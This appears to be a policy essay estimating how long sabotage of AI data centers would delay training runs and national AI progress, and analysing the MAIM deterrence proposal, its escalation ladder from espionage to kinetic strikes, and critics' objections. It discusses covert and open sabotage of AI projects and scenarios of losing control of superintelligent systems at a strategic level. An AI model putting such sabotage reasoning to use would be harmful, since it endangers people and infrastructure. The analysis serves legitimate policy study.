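| Quarter size | 14 days | 104 days | 344 days |
| Half size | 90 days | 120 days | 240 days |
| Full size, rebuilt | 270 days | 270 days | 330 days |

Resuming soon on a small cluster is often better than waiting for a large one. If the developer still has the checkpoint, a replacement cluster that is ready in 14 days and more than about a tenth the size of the original would finish the run sooner than the rebuilt cluster would.

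The delay also depends on when the attack happens. With a checkpoint and a half-size cluster, an attack on day 10 delays the run by 94 days, because nearly all the work still has to be done at half speed. An attack on day 85 delays it by 19 days. Without a checkpoint, the day-85 attack would delay the run by 189 days, so off-site copies save the most time near the end of a run.

These figures assume that the developer repeats the run exactly as before, but training methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to reach a given result falls by a factor of about 3 each year, with a range of 2 to 6. If research continued during the 270-day rebuild, a fresh run started on day 330 would need only about 33 days to match the original, compared with 30 days to resume from the old checkpoint. With progress at the low end of the range, the fresh run would take 48 days. The checkpoint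 is therefore much more valuable if the developer can find chips within weeks than after a long rebuild.

### Where replacement chips could come from

Whether a half-size cluster could be ready in two weeks depends heavily on which company the attacker hits. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used computing power equivalent to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, 615,000.

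Some of these companies depended heavily on one or two sites. Anthropic's largest campus, in Indiana, held around 500,000 H100-equivalents, about 42 percent of the company's total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). SpaceXAI had about nine-tenths of its capacity in two Memphis facilities, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. If Anthropic had lost the Indiana campus, it would still have had more chips than it lost. But it could not simply have joined the remaining chips into one cluster, because they were of several kinds, spread across many buildings, and in use serving customers.

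A rich developer can also sometimes rent an entire working campus. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal left SpaceXAI with fewer chips to fall back on if it lost Colossus 2, which Epoch AI now ranks as the largest AI data center, ahead of New Carlisle.

The five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world total, according to Epoch AI, so a government that wanted to restart a sabotaged run elsewhere would have to negotiate with, or give orders to, only a few owners. Those owners would have to break promises to other customers.

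New chips take longer to get, and the podcast SuperDataScience reported waits of 36 to 52 weeks for Nvidia's data center GPUs in 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying that the company's production, rather than electricity, is the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists specialized memory and chipmaking machines as the other main constraints.

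Factories produce enough chips to replace those in a destroyed campus fairly quickly if other buyers accept delays. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google-designed chips in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, shipping enough to match Colossus 2's 1.475 million H100-equivalents would take about ten weeks. Installation adds time. The cloud company CoreWeave said in 2025 that it needed about three months to get delivered hardware working, and later reduced that to weeks.

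### How long a rebuild takes

The 270 days in the example is less time than most construction projects take but more than the record. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years for a large data center and two to three for a very large one, though builders finished the first Colossus cluster in 122 days. Colossus 2 was scheduled to reach a gigawatt in 12 months, the fastest schedule among the five gigawatt sites that Quartz (2026) describes.

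Getting electricity can take longer than putting up the building. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the building's shell in most American markets and an average wait of four years for power. An owner rebuilding on the same site would already have the land and the grid connection, and perhaps most of the permits. If the attack spared the substation, the owner could avoid the wait for power.

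Nine months is therefore a reasonable guess if the owner is rich, can get chips and has lost only part of the campus, but it seems optimistic for a gigawatt campus that has burned to the ground. For comparison, full repairs at Yandex's damaged sites may take up to six months.

### One run's delay and a country's delay

A 164-day delay to one company's model would usually set its country back by less than that, because other companies are training similar models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the second-best company were 90 days behind the leader, the country would have an equally good model within about 90 days of the original date, however long the leader took to recover.

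This protection would mostly disappear if a government moved all its frontier training into a single national project, and it would shrink if an attacker hit several companies at once. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so delaying every leading American company by 164 days could use up most of that lead.

A developer that loses its main training run can keep testing ideas on its remaining chips and use what it learns in the next run. Epoch AI found that most of the computing capacity OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

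The growth of the industry limits the damage further. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips triples every year, as Epoch AI estimates the world's did in 2025. An attack destroys a share x of the stock, but new chips keep arriving and going into new buildings as planned. The time the country needs to get back to the capacity it had before the attack is, in years,

t = ln(1 + x) / ln 3

By this measure, losing a tenth of the stock causes a delay of about a month, and losing half causes a delay of 4.4 months. Losing the entire stock causes a delay of only 7.6 months, because most chips in a stock that triples every year are less than a year old.

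The five largest sites on Epoch AI's current list contain about 4.9 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025. If that total has roughly tripled again, the five sites hold about 8 percent of it, which is less than a month's growth. But they are among the few places where hundreds of thousands of chips can work on one model, so losing them would hurt frontier training disproportionately.

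The formula assumes that the attacker leaves chip factories and unfinished data centers alone, and that enough finished buildings exist to house the new chips. The United States is well placed to have enough. BloombergNEF's *AI data center build advances at full speed* counts 15.9 gigawatts of data centers under construction there, compared with 3.2 in the Asia-Pacific region.

China has fewer chips but does not seem to keep an unusually large share of them in one place. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's other estimates imply that China had around 2 million at the end of 2025, so the Huawei site would have about 5 percent of them.

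### Anthropic's six-week delay

A voluntary delay offers another way to compare how late a training run starts with how late its capabilities arrive. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Amodei called the delay "very substantial".

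The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, found a much smaller effect on AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the group's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The delay is small mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, explain that a developer holding back its next large run keeps finding better algorithms. When training resumes, it can use all of them at once and may return close to its original path. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough that later stages of training alone could turn them into AI that can match top human researchers. If so, destroying a pretraining run would delay such AI even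 less.

The group's model gives much longer delays for measures that slow research itself:

| Measure | Modeled delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late while research continues | 2 to 3 days |
| Developers wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| The same wait lasts 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
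| From January 2027, only 15 percent of computing capacity can go to improving capabilities | About a year to the "intelligence explosion" |

The 15 percent cap comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which uses "intelligence explosion" to mean very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI. The paper's example developer uses 64 percent of its capacity to improve capabilities, so the cap would cut that share by about three-quarters, to 15 percent. To have a similar effect, a saboteur would probably have to destroy most of the research capacity of all the leading developers and stop them from replacing it.

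Even delays to research don't simply add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model and found that waiting 60 days before using each new AI system would delay superintelligence by about four months in total. Developers would keep using their best existing system, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting to use.

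The figure of 2 to 3 days is probably too low for a serious act of sabotage. Anthropic kept all its chips and could use them for other work during the six weeks, whereas an attack on a campus would destroy chips or leave them without power. After sabotage, engineers might also have to search for an intruder or move a half-finished run to unfamiliar machines, which a planned delay doesn't require. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay even in Anthropic's case, and the model depends on uncertain assumptions about how much AI will speed up AI research. A low estimate also helps the AI Futures Project's case for much stronger limits on AI development.

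The estimate is still useful for an attack that interrupts one run but does not affect the developer's other chips or research team. Such an attack could delay capabilities by only days, even if it delays the run itself by more than a month.

### What bombing did to nuclear programs

Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites to gain time, and experts still disagree about how much delay the strikes caused. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Supporters of the strike point out that Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait nine years later.

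The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the strike on the Osirak reactor made Iraq more determined to build nuclear weapons. The reactor was poorly suited to making material for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have watched it. After the attack, Saddam Hussein began a secret program to enrich uranium instead. Dan Reiter, another political scientist, wrote that its staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the program before it produced a bomb.

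Both sides can be partly right, because the strike removed a possible route to a bomb but also persuaded Iraq to spend far more on another route. Nobody can observe what Iraq would have done with a working reactor, and the time Stuxnet gained is hard to estimate for the same reason.

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July it was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Iran had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before the strikes, and inspectors could no longer verify where it was afterward. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again eight months after the June strikes.

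Iran's missing uranium is the closest parallel to an off-site checkpoint, because it represented years of work in a form small enough to move. In both cases, if an attacker destroys the plant but not the product, the victim can recover much faster than if both were lost. Model weights and code are even easier to protect than uranium, because a company can keep copies on several continents.

An attack would probably spur an AI program differently from how one spurred Iraq's nuclear program. Iraq could expand a small effort many times over, but worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and factories can't quickly make many more chips. An attacked country could still give its developers priority for the available chips, relax construction rules and move training underground or to secret sites. These changes could make the program harder to attack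 again and might eventually leave it with more capacity.

### When weeks become years

An attacker who can strike repeatedly can delay a run for much longer. Suppose each attack stops a cluster for D days without lasting damage, and the attacks come every A days. If the developer has off-site checkpoints, a run that needs L days of computation takes

L / (1 − D / A)

If each attack stops a 90-day training run for 14 days, the run takes about 117 days when attacks come every 60 days and 180 days when they come every 28. If they come every 14 days, the run never finishes. Without checkpoints, the run would need 90 consecutive days with no attack. If attacks also destroyed chips, each one would slow the run further.

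Ordinary repairs can't keep up with that pace, so the victim has to defend the site or leave it. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that developers can rebuild destroyed data centers and move training elsewhere, which makes the effect of any strike uncertain. An attacker would also have to find and hit each new site. Doing so is easiest against gigawatt campuses and hardest if a developer can train on many small sites.

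A delay of years is also possible if the victim cannot replace its chips. Russia is in this position because of sanctions, and the United States could be too if an attack or a blockade stopped chip production in Taiwan. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that building a new advanced chip factory takes four to five years. Training could continue on the chips already installed, and algorithms would keep improving, but the yearly tripling in computing capacity would stop.

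Barnett and Scher list the time it would take a country to build data centers and produce its own chips as an open research question. The published figures do support some rough ranges:

| Attack | Likely delay to the run | Likely delay to the country's AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Brief loss of power or cooling | Hours to days | Close to none |
| Loss of one campus, with a checkpoint and other chips | Weeks to a few months | Days to weeks |
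| Loss of one campus, with no checkpoint or no other chips | Several months to a year | Weeks to a few months |
| Loss of most large campuses at once | Several months to two years | Months to a year |
| Repeated strikes on new sites, or the loss of chip production | Possibly years | Possibly years |

The last column is much less certain than the middle one, because it depends on how far research can progress without large training runs. A few saboteurs might manage the attacks in the first three rows, but those in the last two would require a military campaign, probably against a country with nuclear weapons.

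## The proposal to deter rivals by threatening their AI projects

The threat of sabotage alone could deter a government from pursuing an AI project if it convinced the government that its rivals would never let the project finish. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy based on this idea. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

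### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the danger that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human experts in nearly all cognitive tasks, could pose to other states. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds it will either keep control of the system, and could then undermine its rivals' security, or lose control and endanger every state, including itself.

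*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, attributes the fear of domination more to the speed of invention than to any single weapon. A state with superhuman AI scientists could keep fielding new weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including missile defenses good enough to neutralize a rival's nuclear deterrent. The most likely route to this advantage is what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation builds the next. A lead of a few months could then grow too large for rivals to close.

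The next premise is that rivals would accept neither outcome. Russia would not rely on an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully, and even an ally of the United States would have reason to fear an accident. A government would want a rival's project stopped whether it expected superintelligence to be controllable and feared domination, or doubted that it could be controlled and feared a disaster.

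Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that AI projects are easy to disrupt. The largest data centers are too big and hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. The strikes of 2026 support this for single sites. Keeping a whole country's AI work stopped would be much harder, and critics doubt sabotage could do it.

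If all three premises hold, a state that bids for dominance should expect its rivals to wreck the project before it is finished, so it holds back. This requires no trust or formal agreement between states. A state also doesn't need much AI of its own to make the threat. Russia, for example, has missiles and skilled hackers but only small training clusters, so it could threaten an American project while having little AI for the United States to threaten in return.

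### What is description and what is advice

Hendrycks and colleagues present much of this as a description of current conditions, writing that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in." That claim is well supported on the exposure of data centers, but on how governments will behave it is closer to a prediction. There is no public evidence that any state has sabotaged another's frontier AI project to prevent superintelligence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, asked why no threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress were yet visible, beyond export controls. Two possible answers are that governments did not yet believe superintelligence was close and that any preparations were secret.

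Hendrycks and Khoja think that without agreed rules, the incentive to sabotage rivals' AI projects would lead states to attack early and on poor information. They recommend measures governments should take to create a more stable standoff. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks, but a government that followed their advice would develop more ways to attack.

### The escalation ladder

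Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses in a ladder, from the least to the most violent:

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building, how far along it is and where the work takes place. A government needs this to judge whether sabotage is justified and what to aim at.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers tamper with the training process so that it runs slowly or produces a poor model. The purpose is to hold the project back without a public confrontation.
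3. Open cyberattack. Hackers visibly disrupt the site's cooling or power, which stops the work sooner and shows the owner that someone objects to it.
4. Kinetic attack. Missiles or drones destroy data centers that hackers could not stop. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary.
5. Broader hostilities. The attacker threatens things unconnected with AI, to raise the price of continuing when attacks on the project itself have failed.

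MIRI's reasons for escalating gradually are that the rival gets a chance to back down at each step and the attacker finds out whether a milder measure is enough.

Covert sabotage fits awkwardly into this scheme because deterrence requires the rival to know it is being warned. If the developer mistakes the sabotage for an ordinary fault, its government never learns that another state finds the project unacceptable. Secret sabotage can still delay a project, but it works as a warning only if the victim discovers it or the attacker privately admits to it. Hendrycks and Khoja want early escalations to communicate growing discomfort, and an open cyberattack would do that much better.

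### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to start by explaining the escalation ladder to one another in peacetime, so that the victim of a cyberattack on a data center doesn't mistake it for the start of a general war. Under the proposal, governments would also say what would provoke severe sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest case is a large fleet of AI systems engineering their successors without human involvement. They would leave other red lines somewhat vague at first and have governments clarify them through continuing talks.

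Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building large AI data centers far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with many of their missile silos. Fewer civilians would then die in a strike. Remote sites would probably also make the threat more believable, since a government would hesitate less to attack a data center in a desert than one in a suburb. Distance gives less protection to people elsewhere who depend on the site, such as patients at hospitals that use its cloud services.

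On this view, states should expand their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack so that they need missiles less. A government whose only effective option was an airstrike might wait until its rival had almost finished its project, or might start a war by striking.

Transparency is meant to prevent attacks on the wrong target. From outside, a data center training a dangerous model can look much like one serving customers. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so they need not rely on spies alone. They also suggest using AI software at the site to examine the code and commands running there. It would report only whether the work broke the agreed rules, so foreign inspectors would not learn the owner's secrets. Another proposed tool would verify where chips are. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the technical work on such methods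 as early but promising.

#### The case against hardening

The most unusual recommendation is that states should avoid heavily protecting their AI projects from one another. Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons.

Burying a frontier data center would take years longer and cost much more, and it would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. A developer that did this would fall behind competitors that didn't.

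The other comes from nuclear history. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that neither could expect to attack and survive retaliation. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. By analogy, a state whose AI projects were safe from sabotage would have less reason to hold back, and its rivals might attack before its defenses were finished. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state which hardened its projects while refusing inspections would confirm its rivals' suspicions.

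These reasons are somewhat in tension, because defenses that don't work should not frighten anyone. They are more consistent if hardening works partially or slowly, which is roughly what the engineering suggests. The UAE wants concrete, interceptors and underground halls because Iran has been attacking it, but the same defenses would also make a Chinese or Russian attack harder. Hendrycks and Khoja object only to hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, which does not rule out nets and blast walls. A mountain site with its own missile defenses would be harder to reconcile with their position.

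### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The similar names hide large differences:

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Feared act | A nuclear attack | A bid for superintelligence |
| Main target of the threat | The attacker's cities and society | The AI project |
| When the threatened response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| How the threat deters | Punishment | Mainly denial |
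| What has to stay vulnerable | Cities | AI projects |

Deterrence by punishment means threatening to make a state regret an act even if it succeeds, while deterrence by denial means convincing the state that the act will fail. A simple calculation shows how they differ. Suppose a government goes ahead with a project only if

p × G > C

where p is the chance of success, G is what success would be worth and C is the cost of trying. Denial lowers p, and punishment adds to C. If a project costs 1 unit, would be worth 20 and has an even chance of success, its expected value is 10 and the government proceeds. If sabotage cuts the chance to 2 percent, the expected value falls to 0.4 and the project is no longer worth the cost. But a government that valued success at 1,000 would still proceed at 2 percent, and sabotage would have to push the chance below 0.1 percent to stop it.

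MIRI points out that the top of MAIM's escalation ladder goes beyond denial to punishment. A threat against a rival's ports or power stations would not stop its AI project and could only punish it for continuing. Denial is often considered more stable than punishment, so MAIM becomes more dangerous if attacks on data centers are too weak to stop a project and states have to rely on threats of punishment.

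Under MAIM, sabotage has to happen before the feared system is finished, so leaders must act on an estimate of what a foreign project will become. Nuclear retaliation doesn't require such an estimate, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and a country with nuclear-armed submarines at sea can respond after it happens. Leaders who sabotage an AI project too early attack something harmless, but if they wait too long, the system may already be able to defend itself.

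Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these differences and compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program. They argue that the victim need not know who was responsible, because MAIM does not rely on retaliation. A company that expects somebody to wreck its training run has a reason to hold back even if it could not prove who did it. They also expect MAIM to be temporary, holding off superintelligence for some years until states could move to an arrangement based on verification.

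### Using force to uphold a moratorium

The idea of bombing a data center to prevent superintelligence is older than MAIM. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded MIRI, replied in TIME magazine that this was far too little. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would track every GPU sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, then lower the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Yudkowsky wanted nuclear-armed members to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

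MIRI researchers later turned a similar idea into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalent chips outside a monitored site.

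Article XII of the draft covers enforcement. If there is credible evidence that any state is trying to build superintelligence, a member may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. Except in emergencies, it must first try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publicly state its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex or permanently occupy territory. Members promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows these rules, and an executive council reviews each attack afterward. A country outside the treaty would have made no such promise, and the draft's claim that self-defense justifies attacking it would be legally doubtful.

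Under MAIM, the United States and China would go on competing. Each could train larger models as long as it avoided anything the other found intolerable, and each would decide for itself when to attack. The treaty replaces these separate judgments with a published limit that also binds the enforcers. A state that bombs a rival's data center while training its own models will seem to be trying to get ahead. It has a better claim to be enforcing a rule if it has stopped its own training.

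MAIM and the moratorium are most similar in how the United States and China would monitor each other. Both countries would start as the only members of the treaty's executive council, so if one attacked the other, the two would review the attack together. Scher and colleagues describe deterrence as core to the agreement's effectiveness. MAIM and the moratorium also share an assumption that MIRI identifies, which is that other states can see dangerous AI progress coming and interrupt it in time.

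### What governments have said

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly adopted or formally rejected MAIM. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm has urged policymakers to implement it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Military and intelligence agencies may have undisclosed plans, so public silence is weak evidence of whether the United States or China could sabotage the other's projects.

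The idea has moved closer to official circles in Washington. In September 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration national security official now at the research institute CNAS, published *Superpowers and AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks.) *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the report as a call for the United States to begin preparing options ranging from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and preventive strikes on Chinese data centers. Stokes said the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. The report calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de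 l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps*.

The arms analyst William Hartung called it extremely reckless to strike data centers over what they might do in the future, according to the Chinese-language outlet Chinese Press. The outlet's article, which is commentary and not a government statement, condemns the think tank's report and says China opposes turning technology into a weapon. It also acknowledges that the report is not American policy.

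Governments have not followed the advice against hardening either. The UAE and Russia are planning stronger protection for their data centers. In the United States, Defense.info said in 2026 that the Pentagon had not yet fully applied the thinking behind Golden Dome, the administration's missile-defense program, to AI data centers, and argued that it should.

Iran's warning that it would destroy Stargate UAE, an AI campus, is probably the closest any government has come to making this kind of threat in public. Iran made the threat to protect its own power plants, though, and did not demand that anyone stop training models.

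## Whether threats of sabotage would deter

MAIM works only if a government expects rivals to attack its project once it crosses some line, and would rather hold back than take the risk. MIRI breaks this into seven conditions drawn from general deterrence theory. A state must be unable to reach the feared result without crossing the line. Its rivals must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly, and they must have both the means and the will to attack. The harm they threaten must outweigh what the state hopes to gain, and the state must weigh such harms and gains when it makes decisions. Critics have raised serious doubts about nearly all of these conditions.

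### Seeing a rival's progress in time

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mutual observation they want to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to check for hidden missile deployments. Missiles are much easier to photograph than better training methods. Satellites can find a gigawatt campus, but they can't show what its chips are computing or how good the owner's algorithms are.

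Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would watch chips, computing capacity and data centers but could miss advances in algorithms, model designs and efficient use of data. Arnold's main example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which cost much less to develop than American frontier models and surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations when it was released in January 2025.

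A government could overestimate or underestimate a rival's AI efforts. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotage it. Or it might overlook a new kind of model until China had an unbeatable lead. Governments could also spread false information to make their own progress look slower. And rivals may not tolerate the spying that monitoring requires, because a spy who learns how far a project has come may also learn how to copy it.

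Barnett and Scher say that rivals have to detect and stop dangerous work within the "breakout time", which is how long a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If spies need six weeks to notice, ministers two weeks to decide and hackers one week to act, the response takes nine weeks, which is fast enough if the breakout time is a year but too slow if it is a month. Arnold worries about a breakthrough that takes days or even hours. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months to years between an intelligence recursion (AI research done entirely by AI) and superintelligence. Rivals would have time to respond if the gap were years, but two or three months would leave little time for a second attempt if the first failed.

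Inspections would help, but MIRI argues that using threats of sabotage to obtain them is circular, because a state would be threatening to punish violations that it can't see until its rival allows inspections. It might instead have to threaten things it can see, such as ordinary data centers or targets unconnected with AI, and its rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail. The problem is smaller if espionage already gives the state a partial view, because a government with a well-founded suspicion could ask to inspect one building and learn something from a refusal.

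That partial view depends on weak security. Barnett and Scher point out that AI projects would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but too weak to keep out rival states. The SL5 security standard is meant to keep out those states.

### Where to draw the line

AI takes over AI research gradually, so a state can advance in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, like MIRI, call this a "salami slicing" problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the work of AI coding agents as arguably an early stage of the feedback loop that rivals are supposed to fear. If AI did 60 percent of a developer's research one year, 80 percent the next and 95 percent the year after, a rule against fully automated research would allow all three.

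Testing models doesn't solve this, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, and it is hard to ban one ability without banning the other. MIRI adds that developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that further training and better surrounding software can make a finished model considerably more capable. A model that passes inspection might therefore exceed the limit months later.

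Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. But rivals may have had no wish to do so in peacetime anyway. Vague threats also probably deter sudden acts better than gradual ones, because a state that blacks out a country knows what it is doing, while a company that improves its coding tools every month may honestly believe that nothing important has changed.

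MIRI would move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Governments can count chips and buildings more easily than they can measure automation. But a line there would also stop a lot of work that governments want, and would be much closer to MIRI's moratorium than to MAIM.

### Whether the delay would matter

Losing one campus might set a country back by only days or weeks, and losing most of its large ones by months to a year, according to the estimates given earlier. MIRI concludes that sabotage delays a project but doesn't stop it, and that a delay is too small a penalty to deter a government that expects lasting dominance. In tabletop exercises described by MIRI, people playing the American and Chinese governments have often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. The sample of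 exercises is small, and their outcomes depend heavily on what the designers assume sabotage can do.

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a different difficulty in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state loses its AI program whether it halts the program itself or rivals wreck it, but if it carries on, it at least has a chance of keeping the program.

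Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop AI development, because states can limit it to especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion. A developer could then avoid a recursion and continue its other work. An attack might destroy a campus that also serves customers and trains permitted models, so the developer would lose more by defying the threat than by complying. This answers the RAND argument well as long as the permitted methods are nearly as productive as a recursion, which they won't be if a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an insurmountable one.

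The value of a delay also depends on who gains it. Three months could be decisive for a country that is two months behind, but would do little for Russia, which is much further back. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also argues that algorithms and hardware would keep improving under a deterrence regime until frontier work no longer needed large data centers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could slow progress for a while, and that the extra time might be useful for safety research and negotiation.

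### Attacking a nuclear power

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates the RAND objections and judges that the basic threat is not credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker who wanted only to stop the largest training runs would need to hit far fewer targets, but most of the world's AI chips would keep working.

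The victim might also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike would be even more provocative. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity", particularly while officials regard superintelligence as science fiction.

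Rendall and colleagues also give the best counterexample, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States risked nuclear war to prevent a shift in the balance of power, and they think a state might do so again if a rival's AI systems were evidently in an intelligence explosion. But President Kennedy had aerial photographs of the missile sites, and he began with a naval blockade while he negotiated. A president who wanted to stop a training run would probably have less certain evidence, and a blockade would do nothing about chips already installed.

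Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change. They write that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that governments will find sabotage easier to justify if they come to see a bid for superintelligence as a bid for total power. MAIM may not rely on retaliation, but a state that carried out its threat of sabotage would still have to consider how its victim would respond. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could promise massive retaliation for any such attack while hardening its sites and hiding its progress, though they admit this would be risky.

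An attacker can reduce the risk of retaliation by acting secretly, but secret sabotage usually causes the shortest delays. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think even secret sabotage may stop being possible, because a leading developer could use many AI agents to find and fix its security flaws. If cyberattacks and sabotage by insiders no longer worked, only missiles would be left, and a state might fire them at the wrong building.

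### When striking looks better than waiting

A small calculation shows how these beliefs interact. Suppose state B fears state A's AI project, and let

- q be the chance that the project, left alone, ends in disaster for B, through domination by A or loss of control
- L be B's loss in that disaster
- s be the share of the danger that a strike would remove
- w be the chance that a strike starts a major war
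- W be B's loss in such a war

If B waits, its expected loss is q × L. If it strikes, its expected loss is (1 − s) × q × L + w × W. B therefore does better by striking when

s × q × L > w × W

The table sets both L and W at 100, so that B considers the disaster and the war equally bad.

| What B believes | q | s | w | Loss from waiting | Loss from striking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is probably far off | 5% | 50% | 20% | 5 | 22.5 |
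| A might succeed soon | 30% | 50% | 20% | 30 | 35 |
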